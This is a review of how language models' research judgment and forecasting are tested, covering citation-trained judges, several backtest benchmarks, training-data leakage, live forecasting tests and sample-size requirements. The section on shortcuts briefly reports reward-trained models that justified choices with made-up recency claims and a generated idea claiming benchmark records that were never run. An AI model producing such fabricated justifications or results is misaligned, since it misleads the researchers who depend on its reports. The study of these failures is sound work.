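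They also compared the system with 25 experts in language processing, on 45 pairs chosen to be difficult. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs and the system on 29. The best expert in each topic, chosen after the fact, would have been right on 27. The experts did no better than chance, so picking the winner from a description is hard even for people who work in the area. The system's lead of seven pairs is too small to show which is better.

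### Thirty-three unpublished projects

Every test so far used published papers, and authors rarely publish methods that fail. Wen and colleagues therefore also tested their system on 35 ideas for prompting language models that researchers had implemented in an earlier study. A language model had written half of the ideas and human experts the other half, and implementing each one took over 100 hours. None of the results had appeared online, so they could not leak through the archive or pretraining, and they include failures that a normal archive would lack.

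Wen and colleagues paired each idea with the baseline method it was meant to improve on. Excluding ties left 33 pairs, and the system was right on 21 of them (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least this well about 8% of the time. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 47% to 78%, which includes both the 50% expected from guessing and the 77% from the main test.

The 50% comparison may also be too generous. In each pair, one idea was new and the other was the baseline. If the baseline won in 21 of the 33 cases, a rule that always picked the baseline would also have scored 63.6%. Wen and colleagues do not report how often the baseline won. This is the most realistic test in these studies because the projects' outcomes were not public, but it would need several hundred projects to show how much of the skill carries over.

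### Judgment, popularity or style

The judges often cite popularity in their reasoning. In one 2025 pair, the 30B judge chose Google's report on Gemini 2.5 over a paper on extracting structured information, citing Google's prominence and the attention the report would attract. The judge correctly predicted which would get more citations, but that is weak evidence of which work was more worthwhile. Its accuracy at predicting which paper would get more attention in news and social media also rose from 78.1% to 86.3%, as expected of a model that tracks popularity.

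Other results suggest that the models learned more than to recognize famous names. Tong and colleagues collected 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer scientist, subfield and quarter of the year, and 245 pairs with closely matched topics. Training the two Qwen3 models improved their accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points on these sets. The same-scientist pairs do not fully control for popularity, because one scientist can write about both a crowded topic and a quiet one in the same quarter. Wen and colleagues added the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas, and their system's accuracy hardly changed.

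Training on computer science alone gave mixed evidence of transfer to other fields. It improved Qwen3-30B in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%, but the model reached 81.2% when its training also covered physics. Much of what it learned was therefore specific to a field, such as which topics physicists cite. Qwen2.5-32B, however, did as well in physics after training on computer science alone as after training on every field. Biology was missing from the training data, and after training on all the arXiv fields, Qwen3-30B judged only nine more of 160 pairs of biology preprints correctly.

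Kale and colleagues criticise the citation judge for comparing papers with different research goals, which lets it rely on the topic or on how an abstract phrases its results. Their own judge reads a research goal and an idea, without the results. But each goal in their data comes from a single paper, so the judge can still learn which goals are popular.

Models trained on benchmark results also use shortcuts. Mule and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to explain their choices. One version stopped reasoning and gave only its final answer. Another learned to justify its choices by claiming that an idea was more recent, although the descriptions gave no dates. It still scored 71.4%, since newer methods often do win. Wen and colleagues had a language model propose hundreds of such cues and kept the 289 that they could test. Their system averaged 81.3% on pairs where a cue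 pointed to the winner and 68.5% where it pointed to the loser. The system therefore benefits from such cues but does not depend on any one of them.

Style is the biggest concern for the models that write ideas. Kale and colleagues trained a generator with their citation judge as the reward, and GPT models rated its ideas against real ones with the same goal. By majority vote, 51.7% of its ideas were impactful, up from 30.7% before training. The share rose after training for all three raters, but GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% of the trained model's ideas impactful and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%, so the absolute figures mean little. Kale and colleagues say that the trained model's ideas are more specific and closer to something a team could build. One of those ideas also claims record performance on two benchmarks that nobody had run.

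The strongest evidence is therefore for a narrow skill. Trained judges can tell which of two recent papers will quickly attract more citations, and part of that skill remains after controlling for author and topic. Other models rate the generators' output highly, but this is not yet evidence that the generators propose better research. The system from Wen and colleagues comes closest to research judgment because it predicts which method will score higher on a benchmark, and that result does not depend on the method's popularity. But a researcher must also decide whether the benchmark is worth improving on.

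## Retrospective benchmarks of research judgment

Researchers also backtest ordinary models that were not trained on citations or leaderboards. The tasks are to pick papers that will succeed, predict what a field will publish, or propose questions worth asking. Most of these benchmarks cover AI research and use as-of dates from 2024 and 2025. One covers astronomy and reaches back to 2010.

### Judging papers that already exist

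The task closest to the worked case is in *Proof of Time*. The model sees four papers from the same conference, either ACL 2025 or NAACL 2025, both on language processing, and picks the one that will have the most citations. The as-of date is January 2025 for most models, and the researchers read the citation counts in November 2025. The model can answer directly or work as an agent that searches a folder of papers from 2021 to 2024 without internet access. In other tasks, it predicts which award a paper will receive or which professor wrote an anonymous paper.

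Agents were about 10 percentage points more accurate than direct answers on citations. On the questions about professors, accuracy rose from almost zero to about two-thirds. However, the folder includes each professor's earlier publications, so much of that gain may come from looking up who works on what. Agents did little better on awards, and they often used ten to a hundred times as many tokens.

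The citation test may leak information about the outcomes it asks models to predict. The paper describes the folder as a snapshot from January 2025 but also dates its citation counts to October 2025. If the later date is right, the model can see which topics attracted citations during the year it is supposed to predict. For GPT-5.2, whose training data run to 31 August 2025, the researchers moved the as-of date to September. Both conferences had taken place by then, so the training data may include the test papers and early reactions to them.

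The researchers also compared award predictions for 2025 papers with predictions for papers from 2021 to 2024, which the models had probably read about in training. Seven of eleven models did better on the 2025 papers, three did worse and one scored zero on both. GPT-5.2 rose from 3.5% to 28.7%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 47.2% to 29.5%. Guessing among the four possible awards would score 25%, and the models averaged about 22% on the 2025 papers. Scores near zero suggest that some agents never reached an answer or always favoured a wrong one. Of the 1,759 agent runs the researchers examined across the benchmark, 29% had run out of steps. The award scores are therefore weak evidence about either memory or judgment.

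Ajith and colleagues used conventional statistical models, instead of asking a language model, to predict how many citations each AI paper in PRESCIENCE would receive in its first twelve months. The best method ranked papers moderately well, with a correlation of 0.53 between predicted and actual ranks. Using only the title and abstract gave 0.46, so most of what the best method could predict was predictable from that text alone.

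### Predicting what a field will publish

A researcher usually has to choose a direction before there is an abstract to judge. Ajith and colleagues gave models the earlier papers that an AI paper had relied on most and asked them for that paper's title and abstract. The test papers appeared between October 2024 and September 2025. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 for how closely it matched the real abstract.

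| Answer | Average score |
|---|---|
| A random paper from the same category | 1.27 |
| One of the earlier papers the model was given | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 4.71 |
| GPT-5 | 5.64 |
| GPT-5 agent that can search the earlier literature | 5.86 |
| A paraphrase of the real abstract | 10.00 |

GPT-5 scored less than a quarter of the way from repeating an earlier paper to describing the new one. Even this score overstates its judgment, because the real authors, not GPT-5, had chosen which papers to build on. In a separate task, Ajith and colleagues gave only the authors' names and asked which earlier papers they would rely on. A GPT-5 agent, allowed as many guesses as there were right answers, got about 7% right.

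#### IdeaForecastBench

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* introduces IdeaForecastBench, a benchmark that gives models no such hints. It sorts machine-learning papers into 52 topics. For each topic, a model reads the literature up to the start of a month and predicts five ideas that researchers will pursue next. The benchmark repeats this for each of the 12 months from July 2024 to June 2025, for a total of 624 tests.

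For each idea, a program finds the ten most similar papers from roughly the next four months, and GPT-4.1-mini decides whether any of them matches. To match, a paper must have a problem and method close to the idea's and carry out at least part of the specific idea. A test counts as a success if at least one of the five ideas has a match.

The researchers tested 21 configurations, pairing each of four models with five ways of condensing the literature and adding one specially trained system. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 48.7% of tests when it read up to 20 recent abstracts and in 75.6% when it read a one-paragraph summary of recent work. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, the corresponding rates were 57.1% and 94.9%.

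Qwen2.5-7B is unlikely to have better research judgment than GPT-4.1. The researchers assessed 832 forecasts for breadth without looking at the outcomes and found that the Qwen2.5 models' ideas were broader. Each test had an average of 313 later papers, so a broad idea had many chances to match one. Summaries may have helped for the same reason, since they leave out the details of individual papers. Under a stricter matching rule, the Qwen2.5 models kept their lead with several of the five methods, but the researchers note that this rule does not fully control for breadth.

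#### IdeaTaste

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares whole collections of proposals with the work of whole research communities. Agents built on six language models wrote more than 90,000 proposals from the literature of four areas of AI research, frozen at the end of 2025. The comparison set was about 11,600 papers that researchers in those areas published between January and August 2026.

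One score measures how much the proposals' citations overlap with those of the 2026 papers, and another measures how much their ideas overlap. For the idea score, a language model splits each abstract into a contribution type, problem, motivation, approach and research plan, and agreement on the rarer parts counts for more. Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against one another to set a human baseline. On average, the agents reached about 26% of that baseline for citations and 18% for ideas. They often found the same problems as people but seldom the same approaches. Showing agents a map of the field or one another's earlier proposals did little to raise these scores.

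The human level is hard to reach because someone writing a paper in August 2026 could read the papers from January, which the agents could not, and because research groups often publish follow-ups to their own work.

A proposal that matches no 2026 paper could still be a good idea that everyone overlooked. To check, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and human papers without knowing which were which. The experts rated the proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap in expected chance of success, and gave the worst ratings to proposals that matched no human paper. This makes it less likely that the agents found neglected opportunities. But the experts reviewed the work after the field had chosen its direction, so hindsight may have lowered their opinion of the unmatched proposals.

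Two of the six models, Llama 4 Scout and Claude Haiku 4.5, came out in 2025 and cannot have seen the 2026 papers. They matched more human ideas than the newer models did, although memory of the papers would have favored the newer models. Much of the difference seems to come from Llama. When agents could read earlier proposals about machine learning systems, Llama's idea score was 5.95, compared with 2.30 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 2.32 for the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 13.56 for the human papers. Llama may have better judgment, but it may also have written vaguer proposals that were easier to match, as Qwen2.5 did.

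### Advising a research team

Tian and colleagues built ForeSci around decisions that a research team has to make. Its 500 tasks cover four fast-moving areas of AI and fall into four equal groups:

- choosing which of several directions will gain momentum
- naming an area's main bottleneck and what removing it would make possible
- ranking the options in a research plan
- choosing a suitable conference for a project, which has less to do with whether the project is worth doing

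Most tasks have an as-of date of 30 September 2025 and look six months ahead. Others use the end of December and look three months ahead, and the dates for conference tasks follow submission deadlines. Tian and colleagues used versions of Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.2, GLM-4.6 and Gemini 3 with stated training cutoffs before 30 September 2025. If those cutoffs are accurate, the outcomes postdate the models' training data.

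Models given only the question scored between 0.59 and 0.63 out of 1 for agreement with later developments. Three agent systems that searched the earlier literature scored 0.022 higher on average. They gained more in persuasiveness, scoring 0.050 higher according to a model trained to imitate human reviewers. They also scored 0.051 higher than a simple search system for supporting their decisions with evidence. A team that reads an agent's well-cited report may therefore trust it more without getting much better advice.

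The agreement score is hard to interpret. For two of the four groups, it measures how similar the text of an answer is to the text of the later outcome. In one example from Tian and colleagues, a forecast got a perfect score for factual accuracy but only 0.638 for agreement, barely above the average for plain models. The agreement score cannot easily show differences in judgment if a correct forecast scores about the same as an ordinary one.

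The other scores help explain why better evidence led to only slightly better decisions. In one planning task, an agent scored 0.89 for its use of evidence but 0.20 for agreement. It had found the relevant fact, that the tools for testing embodied AI systems were immature, but ranked this work last because of it, while the reference answer ranked it first because researchers needed better tools. When Tian and colleagues made agents check the step from evidence to conclusion before answering, for example by separating causes from symptoms, agreement rose by 0.028 on average.

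### The astronomy backtest

Mao's astronomy backtest tested questions instead of predictions. It matters more than its size suggests because its later test has as-of dates from 2010 to 2024 and gives scientists up to four years to respond, while the AI benchmarks above allow at most one year.

A system that looks for conflicts between published claims generated ten questions about the atmospheres of distant planets from papers published through 2020. Later papers fully answered two, made progress on seven and raised one independently without settling it. A 2017 analysis had found very little water in the atmosphere of the planet HD 209458b, and one of the answered questions was whether this was real or a product of the method. Three later analyses found a normal amount.

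The apparent foresight may come from hindsight, because people had edited the question before Mao froze it. The original wording assumed that the amount of water was low, and the editors, who knew the later literature, changed it to ask whether that finding was real. Mao published a log of the edits but accepts that a retrospective test cannot exclude this kind of hindsight.

#### Questions from conflicting findings

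Ten questions are too few to compare methods, so Mao ran a larger test with the same as-of date. Most methods supplied 125 questions. GPT-4.1 judged the results by reading the abstracts of the eight later papers closest to each question.

| Source of the questions | Later papers took them up | Later papers answered them | Later papers refuted their premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random old findings, put into a fixed template | 73% | 11% | 0% |
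| GPT-4.1, given old abstracts | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Open questions listed in review articles (49 questions) | 92% | 22% | 0% |
| The most-cited old papers, put into a template | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Conflicting old findings, put into a template | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Conflicting old findings, worded by GPT-4.1 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

To find conflicts, a program searched for pairs of abstracts that disagreed about the same object, such as one reporting a molecule in a planet's atmosphere and another reporting none. This step did not use a language model.

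GPT-4.1's own questions concerned subjects that astronomers went on to study, but only 15% were answered, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 11% for random findings. Only 5% of its own questions named a specific planet or other object, compared with 95% of the questions it worded from conflicts.

The difference in specificity makes the comparison less fair. One good observation can settle whether a named planet has water vapour, but no single paper can settle how clouds affect planetary atmospheres in general. Two contradictory findings also cannot both be right as stated, so later work is likely to overturn one of them. Mao could have tested this explanation by asking GPT-4.1 for equally specific questions. He used one prompt with one model and does not claim that language models cannot find good questions.

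The scores also do not measure whether the answered questions were important. For example, whether one planet has ammonia may matter little even if astronomers have settled it.

#### Four eras

Mao then ran what he called a contamination stress test, repeating the experiment with as-of dates in 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024 and about 50 questions from each method at each date. GPT-4.1's training data end in June 2024, so they could include the outcomes for the first three dates but not the last. The table shows the share of questions that later papers answered.

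| Source of the questions | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 | 2024 | All dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random findings, template | 12% | 6% | 4% | 6% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 22% | 12% | 10% | 16% | 15% |
| Conflicting findings, template | 10% | 6% | 16% | 4% | 9% |
| Conflicting findings, worded by GPT-4.1 | 31% | 26% | 34% | 32% | 31% |

Questions based on conflicts and worded by GPT-4.1 did best at every date. Later papers also refuted the premises of 20 of these 198 questions, compared with 2 of the 200 that GPT-4.1 wrote alone.

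Mao's other conclusions hold up less well. He says that GPT-4.1 alone did no better than random templates, but that is true only of the larger 2020 test. Over the four dates, 30 of its 200 questions were answered, against 14 for the random templates, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time. He also concludes that the foresight comes mainly from conflicts in the evidence rather than the language model. But conflicts put into a template did about as well as random findings over the four dates, and they beat GPT-4.1 alone only in 2020. The conflicts and the model's wording worked well together, although neither did much alone.

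The stress test found no sign that GPT-4.1 relied on memory. Later papers answered 14.7% of the questions it wrote alone for the three earlier dates and 16.0% of those for 2024. But the 2024 figure is 8 questions out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be about 7% to 29%. Later papers also had only about a year and a half to answer the 2024 questions, rather than four years. GPT-4.1's own questions had only two refuted premises, both from 2010, the period it could have read most about, but two cases are too few to show a pattern.

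#### The model as judge

Every figure in both tables depends on GPT-4.1's verdicts, and GPT-4.1 also worded the most successful questions. To check the judge, Mao gave it 90 questions paired with later papers retrieved for other questions. It still marked the papers as taking up the question in 20% of cases, compared with 74% for papers retrieved for that question. The judge can therefore distinguish relevant evidence from irrelevant evidence, but it is lenient.

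A non-expert and a professional annotation team then labelled the same 90 questions. Their agreement was 0.17 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4.1 agreed with the professionals slightly more, at 0.26. Two newer models agreed with each other at 0.60, so checking one model's verdicts against another's would have made the labels look far more reliable than they are. Mao attributes the disagreement to the categories, since even careful readers could not agree on what counts as an answer.

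The comparisons between methods are more reliable than the percentages. Mao also had GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo judge 40 questions from each method. Both found answers to some of the conflict questions worded by GPT-4.1, but none to the questions GPT-4.1 wrote alone or to the conflicts put in a template. They therefore did not confirm that template conflicts beat GPT-4.1 alone. All three judges come from OpenAI and may share the same biases.

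### Where the benchmarks agree and clash

| Benchmark | Task | As-of dates | Time to the label | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof of Time* | Pick the most-cited of four papers | January 2025 for most models | About 10 months | Agents gained about 10 points |
| PRESCIENCE | Write a paper's abstract from its main references | October 2024 to September 2025 | None; the paper itself is the label | GPT-5 scored 5.64 out of 10; repeating a reference scored 4.31 |
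| IdeaForecastBench | Propose five ideas for a topic | Monthly, July 2024 to June 2025 | Up to about 4 months | Summaries raised GPT-4.1 from 48.7% to 75.6% |
| ForeSci | Make a research decision | Mostly September and December 2025 | Mostly 3 to 6 months | Agents beat plain models by 0.022 |
| IdeaTaste | Write research proposals | End of 2025 | Up to 8 months | 18% of the human level on ideas |
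| Astronomy backtest | Write research questions | 2010, 2015, 2020 and 2024 | 4 years; 1.5 for 2024 | GPT-4.1 alone 15% answered; with conflicts 31% |

In most of these benchmarks, models could tell which subjects a field would study but had trouble predicting the specific work. In IdeaTaste, agents matched the problems in the 2026 papers more often than the approaches. In the astronomy test, GPT-4.1 wrote broad questions that many papers touched on and few answered, and in PRESCIENCE the models' abstracts were only moderately close to the real ones. Knowing the subject is useful, but a laboratory working in the field probably already knows what is popular there.

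Searching the earlier literature helped only a little on most tasks in ForeSci, IdeaTaste and PRESCIENCE. The main exception is the large gain from summaries in IdeaForecastBench, though broader ideas may explain part of it. The conflict questions in astronomy suggest that what a system looks for in the literature matters more than how much it reads.

The most obvious discrepancy is between the 94.9% in IdeaForecastBench and the 18% in IdeaTaste, although both measure whether a model's ideas match later papers. IdeaForecastBench requires only one match among five ideas. IdeaTaste measures how much of what the community published appears in the proposals, then divides by a human level. A model with one good broad idea per topic could therefore score very high on IdeaForecastBench and low on IdeaTaste.

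The benchmarks also rank models differently. GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4o in PRESCIENCE, where the answer must resemble one particular paper. Older models scored higher than newer ones in parts of IdeaForecastBench and IdeaTaste, where an idea can match any of hundreds or thousands of papers, so vague writing is an advantage. Testers can avoid this by asking about a specific event. IdeaForecastBench cites CUSP, a benchmark in which models forecast scientific milestones fixed in advance. If testers write such questions after the event, hindsight can influence which milestones they choose.

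### Whether scores fall after the training cutoff

None of these benchmarks shows a consistent fall in scores after the models' training cutoffs. Most models in *Proof of Time* predicted awards better for the newer papers. GPT-5's training ended just before the PRESCIENCE test period, yet it scored about the same (5.64) as GPT-5.2 (5.60), which may have been trained on most of the test papers. Ajith and colleagues report that overlap between training data and test papers made little difference to these scores. The astronomy scores stayed level after the cutoff, and the newer models in IdeaTaste did worse than the older ones.

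Zhang and Stadie proved that level scores cannot rule out leakage. The questions may have become easier at the same time, or a newer model may have gained from memory but lost as much by giving narrower answers. Each explanation is plausible for some of these results.

The type of task probably matters too. A model choosing between two famous papers needs only a faint memory of which one succeeded. To write the abstract of a particular unpublished paper, it would have to recall that paper's contribution, and most of the more than 50,000 test papers in PRESCIENCE are too obscure for that. The lack of a fall in scores on writing tasks is therefore weak evidence that memory doesn't help models in backtests that ask them to pick the winner from two well-known papers.

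## Live tests on outcomes not yet known

A live test doesn't need a leakage estimate like the one Zhang and Stadie attempt, because nobody knows the outcome when the model makes its predictions. But research outcomes can take years to become known.

### A protocol

Suppose a laboratory wants to know in October 2026 whether a model can tell which of its proposed projects will work out. The tester pairs up the projects and asks the model to pick one from each pair. A sound live test would go through these steps:

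1. The tester freezes the model, recording its exact version, instructions and search tools and leaving them unchanged until the last prediction.
2. The tester saves everything the model reads, including search results, with the time of retrieval.
3. The tester writes out each question in full, with the possible answers, the resolution date, the source that will settle it and what happens if the laboratory cancels a project.
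4. The tester fixes the scoring rule, the baselines and the number of questions, so that nobody can pick a flattering measure later.
5. The model answers, and the tester publishes a content hash of the answers.
6. On the resolution date, someone who has not seen the answers reads the outcomes, and the tester publishes the answers with a score for every question.

Others can use the saved evidence to repeat the test and check whether a bad prediction came from missing information or poor judgment. The hash shows that nobody changed the predictions, but it doesn't reveal them beforehand, so they cannot influence the researchers who run the projects.

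### How a live test differs from a clean window

A backtest on a clean window, such as the biomedical test by Li and colleagues, uses outcomes that already exist. The tester gets a score immediately but has to trust the stated cutoff, the archive and the person who chose the questions.

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, ran such a test on 4,974 resolved questions. They required each model's cutoff to fall at least 31 days before the forecast date, but concede that this cannot prove the training data lacked the outcomes. The best model's Brier score was 24.94% worse than that of an existing forecast from a market, crowd or statistical method, but mixing the models' forecasts into the existing forecast improved that forecast by 3.35%.

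A tester can also save the evidence while a question is open and run the models on it later.

| Design | When the outcome became known | What the tester still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest with a current model | Before the training cutoff | The archive, labels and questions, and an estimate of what the model remembers |
| Backtest on a clean window | After the cutoff, before the test | The stated cutoff, the archive and the choice of questions |
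| Replay of saved evidence | After the model's release and the saving of the evidence, before the test | That nobody adjusted the instructions to suit the outcomes |
| Live test | After the predictions | Nothing, as far as leakage is concerned |

### ForecastGym

Tao, Li and Fan built a replay of this kind in *ForecastGym* (2026). On 14 September 2026 they opened a set of 150 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket and Kalshi, two markets where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price serves as the market's probability for the event. All the questions closed within two weeks and had starting prices from 10% to 90%.

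Every two days, the researchers sent searches to four commercial services and saved the results, 131,000 in all. Once the outcomes were known, each model read one service's saved results in date order and made a new forecast at each step. The four main models had come out before 14 September, so their training could not have included the outcomes. The researchers hid the market price from them.

#### Searching again after the event

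To measure how much later information gets past a date filter, Tao and colleagues repeated the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known, asking each search service only for pages published before the forecast date. Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast from the filtered results, and a language model checked how often those results revealed the answer.

| Evidence | Questions whose results all but stated the outcome | Gemini's Brier score |
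|---|---|---|
| Saved while the question was open (Tavily) | 10% | 0.224 |
| Filtered search afterwards, Serper | 43% | 0.194 |
| Filtered search afterwards, Tavily | 60% | 0.137 |
| Filtered search afterwards, Exa | 92% | 0.080 |

The 10% in the first row are mostly facts that were already public or false alarms by the checker. The improvements with Tavily and Exa are statistically significant, but they came only from Gemini reading the answers, and they made it look better than any model or the market did on live evidence. For example, Exa's filter removed every page it had dated after the deadline but kept undated pages, which made up 61% of Exa's results.

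El Lahib and colleagues found a similar jump in their search-filter audit, but they gave the model only the leaky pages. Gemini received everything the filtered searches returned, which is closer to an ordinary backtest. However, 44 of the 60 questions were about sports and culture, where pages previewing a match are often updated later with the score. A filtered search of the scientific literature would probably leak less.

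#### Forecasts from the saved evidence

On the 144 settled questions, the market's last price before each deadline scored 0.176. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.217, Gemini 3.8 Flash 0.218, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 0.220 and Claude Sonnet 5 0.244. Averaging the four models' forecasts did not help. Without search results, every model did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

The choice of search service mattered more than the choice of model. Switching services changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, while the best and worst models were 0.027 apart. On match winners and similar sports questions, the models came within 0.004 of the market, so almost all of their gap with the market came from other subjects.

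Tao and colleagues had Gemini diagnose the cases in which models trailed the market by more than 0.1. It attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models had not seen as to information they had misread. In one case, every search service returned forecasts that an album would sell at most 46,000 copies in its first week, while the market gave a 99% chance of more than 50,000. The album sold 61,000. Search services do not index the sales data that pointed to the higher figure. Gemini had the outcomes when it made these diagnoses, so it may have overstated the importance of some missing facts.

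Research has similar hidden information, in the unpublished failures and tacit knowledge that an archive of papers lacks.

### The same systems backtested and live

*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a running test that accepts forecasts only on questions that are still open. Half of its questions come from prediction platforms, and programs generate the rest from data series such as share prices. At launch, the best models trailed superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores, where lower is better, of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters.

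By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time.

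On questions from prediction platforms, entrants also receive the current market price. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the 527 entrants did worse than that price, and that none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. A system could therefore score well by copying the price. Paleka and colleagues warn that a system can copy market forecasts even when nobody supplies the price. Since May 2023, for example, people on the platform Manifold have been betting on whether an AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and their bets and arguments may appear in training data or search results. A live test of research judgment needs a similar baseline, such as reviewers' scores, to show what the model adds.

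Few systems have both a backtested and a live score. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of analyses by the forecasting site Metaculus, describes three informative cases:

- A system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on past ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the median superforecaster, and 0.1002 on 64 live market questions in August 2025. The scores are close, but the two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, and 64 questions are too few to distinguish the system from the market.
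- Foresight-32B, a small model trained on past questions, scored 0.179 on held-out questions, while a much larger untrained model scored 0.211. It later ranked first on the sports questions of a live benchmark.
- Metaculus tuned a set of instructions for GPT-4.1 until its forecasts came closer to those of the site's users. On more than 350 live questions, the tuned version then earned 2.76 points per question and the original earned 4.71.

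In the third case, the developers rewarded agreement with the crowd as a proxy for accuracy, and the gain disappeared when scoring used real outcomes. Citation counts are also a proxy, so training on them carries a similar risk.

Backtests have also tended to suggest too early that AI forecasts as well as people do. In 2024, one system was reported to have beaten the human crowd on 177 past questions, but the result did not hold on a different set of questions. In live Metaculus tournaments, a team of the best bots trailed a team of professional forecasters by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, puts the gap at 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer, when it was not statistically significant. An AI won another live contest, the Metaculus Cup, in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial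 intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

These results are compatible with those of ForecastGym, which tested standard models reading the same saved pages, whereas the leading bots combine several models and gather their own evidence. Some of the bots' developers improve them by backtesting, or rerunning them on snapshots of past data, which suggests that skill gained on the past can carry over to new questions. But *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that developers who do not backtest have also stayed competitive. Nobody seems to have run a controlled comparison of the two approaches.

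### Live tests of research judgment

Live tests of research judgment are rare. The questions in the tests above are mostly about sports, markets and politics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes live benchmarks for including questions on chess players' ratings and podcast rankings.

The closest examples with people are forecasting panels. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports on 169 people who made forecasts in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the near-term questions had resolved, and superforecasters had been about as accurate as subject experts. This comparison comes close to testing whether expertise improves foresight, but the participants forecast events and trends rather than choosing between research projects.

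Another panel, which includes AI scientists and superforecasters, regularly predicts progress in AI. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the panel's median superforecaster expected AI systems to beat the human benchmark on ForecastBench by 2028. Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute reported likely parity. This is only one example of a forecast made before a research outcome was known.

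Robot scientists test their own predictions. King describes one, Adam, that formed competing hypotheses about yeast genes, then chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them. Its predictions necessarily came before the results. Such a test shows whether a system is right about a fact. King thinks humans are still better at identifying important questions.

Wen and colleagues' test used 33 unpublished projects whose outcomes were not online, but the researchers already knew them. Gracia's paper has "sealed bets" in its title, but the hit rates described earlier come from past topics. There appear to be no published tests in which an AI company sealed a model's advice on the company's pending research decisions and later scored that advice. There also appears to be no large set of registered model forecasts of which papers will win prizes.

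Laboratories could start with experiments they have already scheduled. The model would predict each result, and the actual result might arrive within days. This would test whether the model can predict results, but not whether it can choose which experiments are worth running, because the laboratory would already have chosen them.

### What a live test costs

The main obstacles to live tests are the number of outcomes a tester needs and the time those outcomes take to arrive. Money is a smaller obstacle. The searches for ForecastGym cost about $130.

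Suppose a model picks the better project in 55% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The tester wants an 80% chance of detecting this, called the power of the test, and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if the model is guessing. The number of pairs needed is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780.

The value 1.96 corresponds to the false alarm rate and 0.84 to the power. Because the difference from chance is squared, detecting a small advantage requires a very large test.

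| True accuracy | Resolved pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 60% | about 190 |
| 70% | about 47 |

With 33 pairs, as in the unpublished-project test, a tester can reliably distinguish a model from chance only if its accuracy is about 74% or more. Showing that one model is five percentage points more accurate than another takes about 780 pairs if one model is right and the other wrong on a quarter of the pairs.

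These figures apply to independent pairs. If ten pairs concern the same topic, one development may decide several of them. The standard correction multiplies the required number of pairs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pairs per topic and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a topic. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9 and the tester needs about 1,490 pairs.

Each pair also can't be scored until the label horizon has passed. A tester can register all the pairs on one day so that the waits overlap, but outcomes from a single period are more likely to share a cause. With a five-year citation label, a test registered in October 2026 would end in October 2031. That is too late to help anyone using the model, though the result could still be informative about the training method if developers still use it.

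Researchers can collect evidence once and replay it to test several models, but models released after the questions resolve need new questions. GPT-6.1 Sol came out after all of ForecastGym's scored questions had resolved, so Tao and colleagues tested it but left it out of their ranking.

### Why backtested skill may not carry over

Developers can overfit a system to past outcomes even without leakage. Suppose they try 20 versions on the same 200 past pairs, and every version has a true accuracy of 60%. If the versions' errors are independent, the best score will average between 66% and 67% by luck alone. Versions of one system usually make similar errors, which reduces the effect. In a live test on new pairs, the version with the best score would average 60%.

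Fields also change. Tong and colleagues' older models did worse on papers from 2025, and *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a backtest on daily news in which models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged. Searching for recent information reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. A judge trained on research from 2015 to 2024 may have learned that larger neural networks usually perform better, which would mislead it if progress began to come from other sources.

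When people follow a model's recommendations, the model also affects the outcomes used to test it. If a laboratory runs only the projects the model recommends, nobody learns whether the rejected ones would have done better. Public recommendations can also draw citations to the topics the model favours. The laboratory could get an unbiased comparison by running both projects in a random tenth of the pairs, but it would need 7,800 decisions to collect 780 such pairs.

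To choose a project, a laboratory also needs conditional forecasts of what would happen if it pursued A and what would happen if it pursued B. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested models on conditional questions, about a year earlier, the models did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Models have improved since then, but nobody has published how much of the gap remains.

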